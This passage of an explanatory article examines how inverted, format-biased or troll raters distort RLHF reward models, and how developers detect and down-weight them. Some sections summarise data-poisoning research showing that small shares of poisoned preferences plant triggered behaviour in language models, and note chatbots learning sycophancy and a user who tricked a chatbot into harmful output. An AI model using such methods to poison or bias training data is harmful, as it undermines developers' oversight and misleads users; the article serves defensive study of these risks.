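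We can check those two figures against the formula. For a pair that splits honest raters almost evenly, the best-fitting margin halves at 25% inversion (ε = 0.25). For stronger preferences it halves sooner, at 22% for an 80% majority and 15% for a 95% majority. The smaller model's result is consistent with a dataset of fairly strong learned preferences, but the larger model's result conflicts with the formula, because no preference should keep more than half its margin at 25% inversion. One possible explanation is that Wu trained for a single pass through the data, so the clean model may have stopped training before its margins reached full size.

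Lost margin matters once a developer uses the reward model. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the clean model. After 50% swaps, the picks scored no better than random ones. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

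A weaker signal can also make the model rely more on superficial features. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Random swaps do not favour long answers, so the model probably relied more on length because the labels contained less information about quality.

One of Wu's results is hard to reconcile with the theory. He placed 30% of swaps either on the pairs with the clearest preferences or on the closest calls. Swapping the close calls nearly eliminated the margin in both models, while swapping the clear pairs left it largely intact. By the algebra, swapping clear pairs should do more damage, because turning a 95% preference into 5% changes the target far more than turning 55% into 45%. Wu attributes the result to close calls driving most of the learning. That is true of correct labels, but a reversed label on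 a clear pair should change the model most because it is the most surprising kind. The result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a defence on it.

Scattered errors also did limited harm in other experiments, although the percentages measure different things. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on human comparisons with seven levels of strength. Replacing 25% of the labels with random ones left the models learning about as well as they did with clean labels, and they still learned something at 50%. A random label favours the right answer about half the time, so replacing 50% of labels is roughly equivalent to inverting 25%. Moving every label by one level did almost no harm, because these models learn where the boundaries between levels lie. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the reward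 still improved with more comparisons along the same kind of curve, though the pattern may take more comparisons to emerge. In an older classification experiment, *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016), simulated annotators flipped correct labels, and performance dropped considerably only when a large proportion of the annotators did so consistently.

### Raters who always choose the list

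Now suppose that a share ε of the raters always pick the answer with a numbered list, and that the rest judge honestly. If honest raters pick the list with probability p, the labels favour it with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε

Inverted raters pull every pair towards an even split, but these raters pull the list towards certain victory. If honest raters prefer the prose version, the order reverses once p′ passes one half, which happens when

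ε > (½ − p) / (1 − p)

| Honest raters who prefer the list | Share of list-lovers that reverses the order |
|---|---|
| 49% | 2% |
| 45% | 9% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 10% | 44% |

One persona in fourteen, or 7%, can therefore reverse the majority only when at least 46% of honest raters already prefer the list. A third of the panel could reverse a clear majority. Raters who always reject lists have the opposite effect, and if they make up 9% of the panel, they turn a 55% preference for the list among honest raters into a minority.

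The same reasoning applies to scores. If a share ε of raters gives every list a 10, a list that honest raters score 6 will average 6 + 4ε, which exceeds the score of a prose answer that averages 7 once ε passes 25%.

The reward model learns a narrow bias, such as a preference for lists, as a bonus for the format. When two responses have the same content and only one is a list, honest raters split evenly. If 20% of raters always choose the list, 60% of the labels favour it, and the best-fitting bonus is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model also applies this bonus to lists that no biased rater saw, including lists that give harmful advice.

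### The share that matters is local

A list-lover does harm only when exactly one of the two answers has a list, so the ε in the formula must be the share of biased labels among those pairs. That share can be far larger than the share of biased labels in the whole dataset.

If 5,000 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons are between a list and prose, and raters who always choose the list label 1,000 of those, their labels are 1% of the dataset but 20% of the pairs that determine how the model scores lists. If the other raters choose the list 45% of the time, the overall rate rises to 56%, and the majority preference changes from prose to lists. If 1,000 labels were instead flipped at random across the whole dataset, the rate would rise only to 45.1%.

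When each rater receives a random selection of pairs, the local share equals the share of raters with the bias, no matter how rare lists are. The local share is higher when biased raters label a disproportionate number of the relevant pairs, which could happen if a developer sent all medical questions to the few personas with medical backgrounds and one of them was corrupt.

Some statistical models let the error rate vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses the inversion formula with a separate flip rate for each example. Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold for varying rates too, with ε set to the average. But the guarantee limits only the overall error across all pairs, which can stay low even if the model misjudges nearly every pair with a list.

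### Format bias from less than 1% of the data

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how few biased comparisons it takes for a reward model to learn to prefer a format. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every pair that contained bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the other did not. They trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in format. An unbiased model should favour the formatted version about half the time.

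| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the first increase for bold text could be chance, but the first increase for lists could not. The preference for lists appeared almost at once, at 0.14% of the data (at most 100 pairs), and then grew slowly. The preference for bold text grew mainly between 0.35% and 0.70%.

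These numbers do not mean that 1% of bad raters could do the same to an ordinary dataset, because Zhang and colleagues had deleted all the other pairs with the format, leaving only the biased ones. In a standard version of UltraFeedback, about 3% of answers contain bold text, so at most 6% of pairs have it in only one answer. If those pairs had stayed in, an extra 0.70% of biased pairs would have been about 11% of the relevant pairs, just enough to turn a 45% preference for bold text into a majority. Lists are much more common, so the same addition would have made less difference. The win rates count how often the formatted version scored higher, not by how much, so even 88% could reflect a small bonus.

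The experiment is a better model of rare features, for which one biased persona may supply most of the labels.

A whole panel may also share a format bias. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge without a persona, the same kind of matched pairs. It chose the bold version 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.75% and the list 75.75%. Human raters in existing datasets also tended to prefer bold text and lists, but less strongly, and they did not share GPT-4's preference for emojis. If these preferences persist when a model plays a persona, every persona on that model has the same targeted bias, and ε is close to 1 no matter how varied the biographies are. This is an inference, since the study did not test personas.

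### Five features in ordinary training data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for similar biases in reward models that nobody had deliberately corrupted. They studied length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and their majority judgment served as the standard. The team then tested four reward models trained on the same 80,000 comparisons, the Skywork data.

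Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, and for vagueness and jargon they disagreed more than half the time. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. A strong preference for a format does not prove an error, however. The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and disagreement was lower for lists than for any other feature.

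To trace the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer had a list, human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. By the formula above, a dataset would show the 65.5% rate if 31% of its raters always chose the list and the rest were indifferent. Honest raters would also produce that rate if lists were often clearer, so we can't tell from the comparisons alone which explanation is right.

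The paper argues that reward models magnify small imbalances of this kind. Its counts support that for jargon, but not for length or vagueness. In the same sample, raters chose the longer answer in only 46% of pairs, and when just one answer was vague, they chose it about 4% of the time. Yet the trained models favoured both longer and vaguer answers. On the matched pairs, extra length correlated at −0.09 with human choices and +0.67 with the models' choices. Something besides a majority of biased labels must contribute, perhaps the initial language model or other features that correlate with length. Removing every biased rater might therefore leave some of the bias.

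### From a biased reward to a biased chatbot

Further training can turn a small bonus into a frequent habit. Developers usually balance reward against distance from the starting chatbot, with a weight β on the distance. In theory, the best chatbot under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its old probability) × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's reward. Take the bonus of 0.41 from a panel with 20% list-lovers, and β = 0.1, the value that Zhang and colleagues used in some of their runs. The odds of a list grow by a factor of e^4.1, or about 60. A chatbot that used lists in 30% of its answers would use them in about 96%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the direction is the same.

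Inverted raters shrink every r in this formula, so the chatbot stays closer to where it started and improves less. A developer can partly compensate by choosing a smaller β, which restores the size of the rewards but not the precision lost to extra noise. No choice of β, however, removes a bonus for lists introduced by narrowly biased raters.

Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia's *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related way that biased comparisons lead to a chatbot that agrees with its users too readily. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), to a first approximation, training makes a behaviour more common if, among the answers the chatbot already gives, those with the behaviour earn a higher average reward than those without it.

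Zhang and colleagues observed such growth when they trained chatbots with a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. One method scored a fixed batch of answers, while the other repeatedly generated new answers, scored them and retrained the chatbot. After 20,000 prompts, the repeated method had produced about as much bias as the fixed batch had with 60,000, and it went on to produce more. Adding a list is easier than improving the advice, so a chatbot trained to increase its reward learns the format early.

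### Why average accuracy barely moves

A reward model can become strongly biased without a noticeable drop in its test accuracy, because the drop equals the share of test pairs that the bias affects times the fall in accuracy on those pairs. If the bias affects 2% of the pairs and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by 1.2 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues counted how many pairs in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, could reveal a preference for lists. A model that favours lists loses a point only where the worse answer has a list and the better one does not. These pairs make up 0.64% of the ordinary chat pairs and 0.31% of the reasoning pairs, but 8.36% of the safety pairs. For bold text the figure is at most 0.13% in any category, so a reward model could always favour bold text and lose almost no points.

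Bharadwaj and colleagues found the same insensitivity in the other direction. They retrained their reward models on extra comparisons that penalised length, jargon and vagueness. The models' preference for the version with more jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the 20.9% rate among humans, and their preference for vague answers fell from about 61% to 38.5%. Despite these large changes in behaviour, average RewardBench scores changed by about 0.9%.

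Earlier research on data poisoning documented this combination in more extreme form. For the benchmark *POISONBENCH*, first released in 2024, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned 3% of one preference dataset and 5% of another and tested 22 language models. In one set of tests, the attack's average success rate ranged from under 1% for the most resistant model to about 82% for the most vulnerable, and larger models were not reliably safer. Without the hidden trigger, most models behaved within about 2% of their normal level. The logarithm of the planted behaviour's frequency rose roughly linearly with the poisoned share, which Fu and colleagues varied from 0.01% to 5%.

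The minimum share of poisoned data needed to change a model's behaviour depends on the training method. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that 0.5% was enough when a chatbot learned directly from comparisons, whereas methods that train a separate reward model first had needed at least 4%. Both figures concern behaviour tied to a trigger that honest data hardly ever contain, so the local share is close to 100%, as it was in the format experiment. They are not estimates of how many inverted or list-loving personas a panel can tolerate. *LLM Hypnosis*, presented at ICLR in 2026, reports that feedback from just one ordinary user can lastingly change a model's behaviour while its general abilities stay the same.

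## Six kinds of troll and the case for judging users as well as single labels

A developer who can find bad raters before training can avoid much of this damage. Meta ran an early test of how to find them when it was preparing to let a public chatbot learn from its users' feedback and expected some of those users to be trolls. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to compare ways of detecting trolls. A script assigns real utterances to imaginary users and corrupts some of their labels, without using a language model to play personas.

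The task is also simpler than rating a chatbot's answers. Users mark an utterance as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from their labels. The utterances come from a pool of 30,000, of which 10% are unsafe. Half are ordinary, and the other half are deliberately difficult inputs from crowdworkers.

### Six scripted trolls

In the main tests, half the users are helpers, who label everything correctly, and half are trolls of one type. A standard troll reverses a share N of its labels. A master troll does the same with difficult utterances. A lazy troll labels at random with probability N. A safe troll marks everything safe, and an unsafe troll marks everything unsafe. A gaslight troll submits only difficult unsafe utterances and marks them all safe.

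A label-transition matrix describes each type. It gives the probability of each reported label for each true label, so a standard troll has

| True label | Reports "safe" | Reports "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 − N | N |
| Unsafe | N | 1 − N |

Each row adds up to 1, so the two error probabilities are enough to describe the other matrices. The last column of the next table gives the share of wrong labels if N is 80% and a tenth of the utterances are unsafe. The lazy troll's row assumes that a random label is right half the time. Ilagan (2023) later used N values of 80% and 95% in *Learning to love diligent trolls*.

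| User | Utterances | Marks safe as unsafe | Marks unsafe as safe | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Standard troll | Ordinary | N | N | 80% |
| Master troll | Difficult | N | N | 80% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | N/2 | N/2 | 40% |
| Safe troll | Both kinds | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Unsafe troll | Both kinds | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult, unsafe only | never arises | 1 | 100% |

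The standard troll acts almost like a rater whose labels have all been reversed, and the lazy troll makes random errors. The safe troll and the gaslight troll treat unsafe utterances identically, but the gaslight troll also chooses what to label, so it produces ten times as many wrong labels.

### Scoring labels without knowing the right answers

Ju and colleagues assumed that the developer has no trusted labels, so their methods compare each label with the prediction of a model trained on other labels. They use cross-validation, which splits the training data into three parts. A classifier trains on two parts and predicts the labels of the third, and this repeats until every part has predictions. Each label gets a score f(x), which is high when the prediction contradicts the user's label. If a user marks "you're an idiot" as safe and the model gives it a 90% chance of being unsafe, we can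 set f(x) to 0.9.

Developers usually keep a separate validation set to decide when to stop training, but here that set also contains trolls. The team therefore cleaned the training labels, trained a second model on them, used that model to clean the validation set, and then trained the final classifier.

They compared several ways of using the scores:

- Label removal drops every label whose score exceeds a threshold.
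- Label flipping reverses those labels instead.
- User removal drops everything from a user if too many of that user's labels contradict the model.
- Combined removal applies both the user check and the label check.
- The soft score mixes a label's own score with the scores of the user's other labels, and drops the label if the result is too high:

score = αf(x) + (1 − α)g(other examples by the same user)

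Here g summarises the other scores, and α sets how much the label's own score counts.

Suppose a standard troll labels ten utterances, eight of them wrongly. The model's predictions contradict seven of the wrong labels, which score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70. The model misses the eighth, which scores 0.35. The two correct labels score 0.10 and 0.05. In the table, every threshold is 0.5, α = 0.5, and g is the mean.

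| Method | Labels kept | Wrong labels left | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Label removal | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Label flipping | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| User removal | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Combined removal | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Soft score | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The soft score catches the eighth wrong label because the troll's other nine scores average 0.68, which raises this label's score from 0.35 to 0.52. The correct label that scored 0.10 rises only to 0.41, so it is kept. The same formula protects a helper with an unusual opinion, because a label that scores 0.70 falls to 0.40 if the helper's other labels average 0.10.

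### Why a user's record helps

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Meta's report on the chatbot itself, summarises the error rates of the final classifiers. Soft bootstrapping, one of the methods in the table, leaves the labels unchanged and trains the model on a blend of each label and the model's current prediction.

| Method | Helpers only | Half standard trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of who is a troll | 4% | 8% |
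| No cleaning | 4% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% |
| Label flipping | 6% | 23% |
| Label removal | 5% | 19% |
| User removal | 6% | 23% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% |
| Combined removal | 5% | 12% |

Combined removal eliminates 19 of the 23 points of error that a developer could avoid by knowing exactly who the trolls are. But according to Ilagan, who used the same test set, the set contains 900 safe and 100 unsafe utterances. If the error rates count all utterances equally, a classifier that labels everything safe would have an error rate of 10%, lower than that of every practical method in the right-hand column.

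A simple calculation shows why it helps to judge users by many labels. Suppose the cross-validated model is right about 70% of utterances, roughly what training without cleaning achieved. It would contradict 30% of a helper's labels and 62% of the labels of a standard troll with N = 80%, so one contradiction is weak evidence that a user is a troll. With ten labels per user, removing everyone with at least five contradictions would catch 87% of the trolls but also remove 15% of the helpers. With 50 labels per user and a cut-off of 23 contradictions, only about 1% of each group would be misclassified. The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are spread evenly over users.

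Despite this, user removal alone did worse than label removal. It keeps or drops all of a user's labels together, even when a troll or helper is close to the cut-off. In the example above, if the model had contradicted only four of the troll's labels, user removal would have kept all ten, including the eight wrong ones. Combined removal would still have dropped the four contradicted labels. A stricter cut-off would catch more trolls but also remove more helpers, and user removal raised the error from 4% to 6% even with no trolls present. Combining the checks allows a more lenient cut-off for users, because the label check can catch some of the wrong labels from trolls who pass the user check.

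All these methods depend on the model learning more from honest labels than from dishonest ones. With half the users trolls and N = 80%, 40% of the labels are wrong, so correct labels are still a small majority. Ilagan argues that a coordinated majority of trolls would outweigh the honest labels. He had several scripted users label each utterance and inferred their habits from the overlaps. This worked even when 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, but it did poorly when the trolls labelled at random. He did not compare it directly with cross-validation because he lacked the computing power.

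### Gaslight trolls and the harm from incomplete cleaning

Cleaning the data made the classifier worse when the trolls were gaslight trolls. Its error rate was 21% with no cleaning, 28% after combined removal and 38% after user removal.

The detection figures for user removal look much better than the final error. Precision, the share of removed material that was bad, was 100%, so user removal removed no helpers. Recall, the share of bad material that was removed, was 63%, so more than a third of the trolls' material stayed in the data. In the ten-label example, if wrong labels count as bad, label removal has a precision of 100% and a recall of 88%, while user removal has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%.

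The composition of the data shows why that is too much. Suppose helpers and gaslight trolls each supply 100 utterances. About ten of the helpers' utterances are unsafe and correctly labeled, while all 100 of the trolls' are unsafe and wrongly labeled. Half of all labels are then wrong, but among unsafe utterances 91% are. Removing 63% of the trolls' labels leaves 37 wrong labels and about ten correct ones on unsafe utterances, so 79% of those labels are still wrong. Recall would have to exceed 90% for the correct labels on unsafe utterances to outnumber the wrong ones.

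The same imbalance can cause the label check to flag the helpers' correct labels. If the cross-validated model learns from the trolls that insults are safe, its predictions contradict the ten correct warnings, and combined removal may delete those warnings. The helpers still pass the user check because the predictions match their 90 safe labels, which is consistent with the perfect precision.

This explains why cleaning might not help, but not why user removal nearly doubled the error. Removal may have left the best-disguised insults, which are hardest for a model to tell from harmless remarks. The classifier seems to have become confused rather than simply permissive. Only 10% of the test utterances are unsafe, so if the error rates count all utterances equally, at least 28 of the 38 percentage points of error come from safe utterances that the classifier marked unsafe. Whatever the cause,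 developers should check the final model as well as the filter's precision.

Real users sometimes behave like gaslight trolls. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes one who praised a chatbot's replies after tricking it into producing harmful content. A single case doesn't show how common this behavior is, but a system that treats praise as a sign of quality would learn from that praise.

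### What happened with real users

Ju and colleagues also tried their methods on 527 utterances from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3. Shuster and colleagues report that the methods that used each user's record were again better at detecting trolls, and Meta planned to filter future feedback this way. The sample is small, with an average of between six and seven utterances per conversation.

The two Meta papers define the soft score differently. In Ju and colleagues' formula, α = 1 judges each label alone, while α = 0 removes f(x) and leaves only the user's other labels. Yet they say that α = 0 judges each label alone. Shuster and colleagues describe the soft score as f(x) plus α times the sum of the user's other scores. With that definition, α = 0 does leave only each label's own score, so Ju and colleagues' remark probably refers to it.

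A sum grows with the number of labels. A helper whose 100 labels average 0.10 has a total of about 10, while the troll in the example has only 6.5. Unless everyone rates the same number of answers, an average is safer, because a sum penalises the busiest raters.

In a larger test, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) used 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from real users of BlenderBot 3 to train a reward model that classifies messages as good or bad. Removing users who disagreed too often with a cross-validated model raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers reached 88.8%, so removing users closed only about a sixth of the gap. Adding the cleaned reactions to the crowdworkers' labels raised accuracy to 89.2%. The test labels also came from crowdworkers, which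 may have favoured the model trained on crowdworkers' labels.

The gain was small partly because most of the hostile users still rated messages honestly. Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of users as adversarial because their conversations contained many messages that a safety classifier had flagged. When these users liked a message, crowdworkers rated it good 80.9% of the time, compared with 76.6% for messages in the same conversations that drew no reaction. In ordinary conversations the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. Likes from adversarial users were therefore less informative, but they still tended to mark better messages. Removing everyone who typed insults would have discarded a good deal of honest feedback.

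### Later ways of checking a rater

Some later methods judge users without cross-validation. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight human crowdworkers labelled each Reddit post as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. The researchers found that several prolific workers were labelling without reading, despite platform approval ratings of at least 98%. They removed workers who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than a quarter of the time, and had others relabel the posts. Agreement in the two affected batches rose from 0.746 and 0.710 to 0.866 and 0.908. These figures do not measure accuracy, because replacing the people who disagree most will always raise agreement somewhat. The cut-off is also lenient, since someone choosing among the three labels at random would match the majority about a third of the time.

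When each answer has only one rater, there is no majority to consult. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get around this by drawing the two answers in every comparison from two chatbots, one better than the other. If careful raters prefer the better chatbot's answer with probability μ, their model of a user is

P(user picks the better chatbot's answer) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. With μ = 0.74 and 50 comparisons, an attentive user should pick the better chatbot about 37 times and a careless one about 25 times. The difference is more than three standard deviations. The developer needs to know μ in advance, since an attentive user with μ = 0.6 behaves exactly like one with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels.

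They tested the method on 400 simulated users without personas, whose honest choices came from a reward model. In one set-up, a fifth of the users had an attentiveness of only 0.2. Keeping the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised the trained chatbot's win rate against its starting version from 63% to 67%. When both answers came from the same chatbot (μ = 0.5), filtering left the win rate at 59%, compared with 67% with perfect knowledge of who was attentive. The best cut-off depended on how many users were careless, because strict filtering also removes useful data.

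Cai and Li's formula cannot represent a troll, because η, the rater's attentiveness, cannot fall below 0. An inverted rater would pick the better chatbot 13 times out of 50 and have an estimated η close to 0. Filtering would still remove this user, but allowing η to go down to −1 would let the developer reverse the user's labels and keep them.

Removing users outright has a cost that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out: it may discard valid information along with the noise. The paper suggests giving inconsistent raters less weight as one alternative. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do something similar for each label. If p is the probability that the current model assigns to a rater's choice and η is now the rater's estimated reliability, the confidence in that label is

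w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

A rater's reliability is the average of w over all their labels, and training alternates between updating the model and updating the reliabilities. Suppose a surprising label has p = 0.3. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.79, and the label still counts in favour of the rater's choice. At a reliability of 0.5, w is 0.3, and at 0.2 it is 0.10, so the label counts mostly as evidence for the opposite choice.

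On comparisons from 227 human annotators, this weighting raised a Llama-3-8B chatbot's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and a Mistral-7B chatbot's from 28.8% to 31.8%. Nobody knew which annotators were unreliable, so the gains do not prove that the ones with low weights were bad raters. The method also has the weakness that gaslight trolls exploited. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that if the initial model has badly wrong preferences, it may place high confidence in wrong labels.

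Trolls who behave normally most of the time can evade checks on their overall record. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attackers on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. The attackers always voted for one target model when it appeared. The defence calculated how likely an ordinary voter would be to cast each user's votes and flagged the least likely 1%. It caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but those who followed the public ranking instead easily escaped. Publishing a slightly false ranking would expose them but make the leaderboard less useful.

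### Applying the checks to personas

Nobody seems to have tested these methods on simulated raters, but personas suit them well. A developer can store a persona identifier with every label, and each persona usually supplies enough labels to be judged on them. In the data of both Castricato and colleagues and Sprejer and colleagues, each persona supplied at least 100. The identifiers don't help, though, if the developer keeps only the average of the personas' scores.

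Developers can also question a persona again, whereas a chatbot company, as Cai and Li note, cannot make its users repeat their judgments. This matters most for targeted bias. Suppose a model contradicts an honest persona on 30% of pairs, and 5% of pairs compare a list with prose. A persona that always rejects lists might contradict the model on all of those, but its overall rate would rise only to 33.5%, less than one standard error above normal for 100 labels. The five relevant pairs in its record are too few to reveal much, but a developer who already suspected a bias against lists could find out at little cost by having the persona judge another 50 such pairs.

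If the personas share a bias, such as a preference for bold text, cross-validation will treat it as normal, and a persona that correctly ignores bold text may look like the troll. Running the same personas on a second language model could reveal the bias if the second model does not have it.

The safety task also had mostly clear right answers. Where honest tastes differ, high disagreement alone justifies inspecting a persona but not deleting it. A persona is easier to inspect than a human user because the developer can read its description. If the description is of a "tech-savvy supervillain", the developer can rewrite it and regenerate the persona's labels.

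## Estimating each rater's reliability from overlapping labels

Meta's filters need a trained model to predict what each label should be. When several raters label the same items, a developer can instead check the raters against one another. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, to estimate how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true entries.

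Dawid and Skene estimate the right answers and each rater's error rate together. They start with a guess at the answers and use it to estimate how often each rater is wrong. They then use those error rates to weigh the votes and improve the answers, and repeat the two steps.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use a version of this method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) to clean the comparisons that train a chatbot. Their raters were people, but the mathematics would be the same for personas.

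### Two alternating steps

RGPO assumes that each pair of answers has one of three hidden true labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each rater reports one of the same three labels. Rater j has a confusion matrix Cⱼ, whose entry Cⱼ(t, k) is the probability that the rater reports k when the true label is t. This matrix is like the label-transition matrices for Meta's scripted trolls, except that its entries are not known in advance. The share of all pairs whose true label is t is π(t).

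The first step holds the matrices fixed and works out how probable each truth is for pair i:

γᵢ(t) = π(t) × (product of Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ) over all raters j of the pair) / (the same expression summed over all three truths)

Here yᵢⱼ is the label that rater j gave. A candidate true label is probable if it is common overall and if these raters, given their individual habits, would often give these labels when it is correct.

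The second step holds those probabilities fixed and counts again:

Cⱼ(t, k) = (sum of γᵢ(t) over the pairs that j labelled k) / (sum of γᵢ(t) over all the pairs that j labelled)

π(t) = average of γᵢ(t) over all pairs

If the first answer has a 90% probability of being better, the pair adds 0.9 to the rater's record for pairs where the first answer is better, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the records for the other two possible true labels.

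Each round's estimates make the observed labels at least as likely as the previous round's did, so the estimates settle, though possibly on the wrong values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, note that different starting guesses can lead to different results. They compute a better starting guess by dividing the raters into three groups and comparing the groups' average labels.

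### How an inverted rater's vote becomes useful

Suppose raters A and B are right 80% of the time and rater C, who is inverted, is right 10% of the time. For simplicity, there are no ties, and each answer is equally likely to be the better one. Answer 1 is the list of stain-removal tips and answer 2 recommends boiling water and bleach. A picks answer 1, while B and C pick answer 2, so answer 2 wins the majority vote.

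If answer 1 is better, A is right and B and C are wrong, and the probability of these votes is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144. If answer 2 is better, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. The odds are therefore 9 to 1 for answer 1. A's and B's votes cancel, and C's vote for answer 2 is evidence against it.

The developer doesn't know at first that C is inverted. The next table shows how the two steps would reveal this if all three raters had labelled the same large set of pairs and the procedure started from the majority vote.

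| Round | Estimated reliability of A and B | Estimated reliability of C | Odds for answer 1 in the pair above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 42% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 82% | 24% | 3.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 82% | 17% | 4.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 81% | 13% | 6.9 to 1 |
| Eventually | 80% | 10% | 9 to 1 |

A and B agree with each other on 68% of pairs, but each agrees with C on only 26%. C is therefore outvoted on most pairs, which lowers C's estimated reliability. The lower estimate changes the inferred answers, and the new answers lower the estimate further.

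In this example, the majority is right on 67% of pairs. Deleting C and tossing a coin whenever A and B disagree would raise that to 80%. Keeping C but reversing C's votes would raise it to 93%, because a rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) defines a rater's effective ability as the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the chance of a correct label, so a rater is useless only when guessing at random (p = 1/2).

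### Votes that never count as negative

RGPO first uses the matrices to give each pair its most probable label and to drop the pairs it infers to be ties. It then uses them to set how strongly each remaining pair affects training, and the inverted rater causes a problem again at this step.

For this second purpose, Huang and colleagues reduce each matrix to one number, the average of its three diagonal entries, which are the rater's chances of being right under each truth. They weight each vote by that number, leaving out votes for a tie, and compute the share of the weighted vote that each answer receives. An even split gives a consistency s of 0, and a unanimous vote gives 1. In full, s is 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the two shares in bits. The pair's weight in training is then

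weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

with λ = 1 in the main experiments.

In the example, A and B have a reliability of 0.8 and C has 0.1. Answer 1 gets 0.8 of the total of 1.7, or 47%. Answer 2, the wrong answer, gets 53% because C's vote still counts slightly in its favor. The consistency is therefore only 0.003, and the pair gets a training weight of 0.50, the same as an evenly disputed pair, even though the first step gave odds of 9 to 1 for answer 1.

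The weights can even rank other voting patterns in the wrong order. If A and B pick answer 1 and C picks answer 2, the odds for answer 1 are 144 to 1, and the weight is 0.80. If C also picks answer 1, the odds fall to 1.8 to 1, because C is an inverted rater, whose vote for an answer is evidence against it. But the pair then gets the highest possible weight, 0.88, because the vote is unanimous.

A vote weight that can be negative would fix this. The natural choice is ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives A and B 1.39 each and C −2.20. Huang and colleagues could also have computed the consistency from γ, the probability that they had already estimated. With γ at 90% for answer 1, the training weight would be 0.74. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses weights that can be negative in a different setting. There, a reliability of one half makes a label uninformative, and anything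 lower reverses the label's direction. However, it weights each comparison separately and does not combine evidence across a rater's labels.

RGPO's shortcut does limited damage. The chatbot still trains on the right answer, only less strongly. Because the weights run from 0.50 to 0.88, even the most disputed pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

Averaging the diagonal of the confusion matrix does more harm when a developer wants to find trolls. With three labels, a rater who guesses at random, one who calls everything a tie, and one who recognises every tie but reverses every preference all score one third. Their confusion matrices are very different, so the developer should read those instead of the average.

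### Results with human annotators

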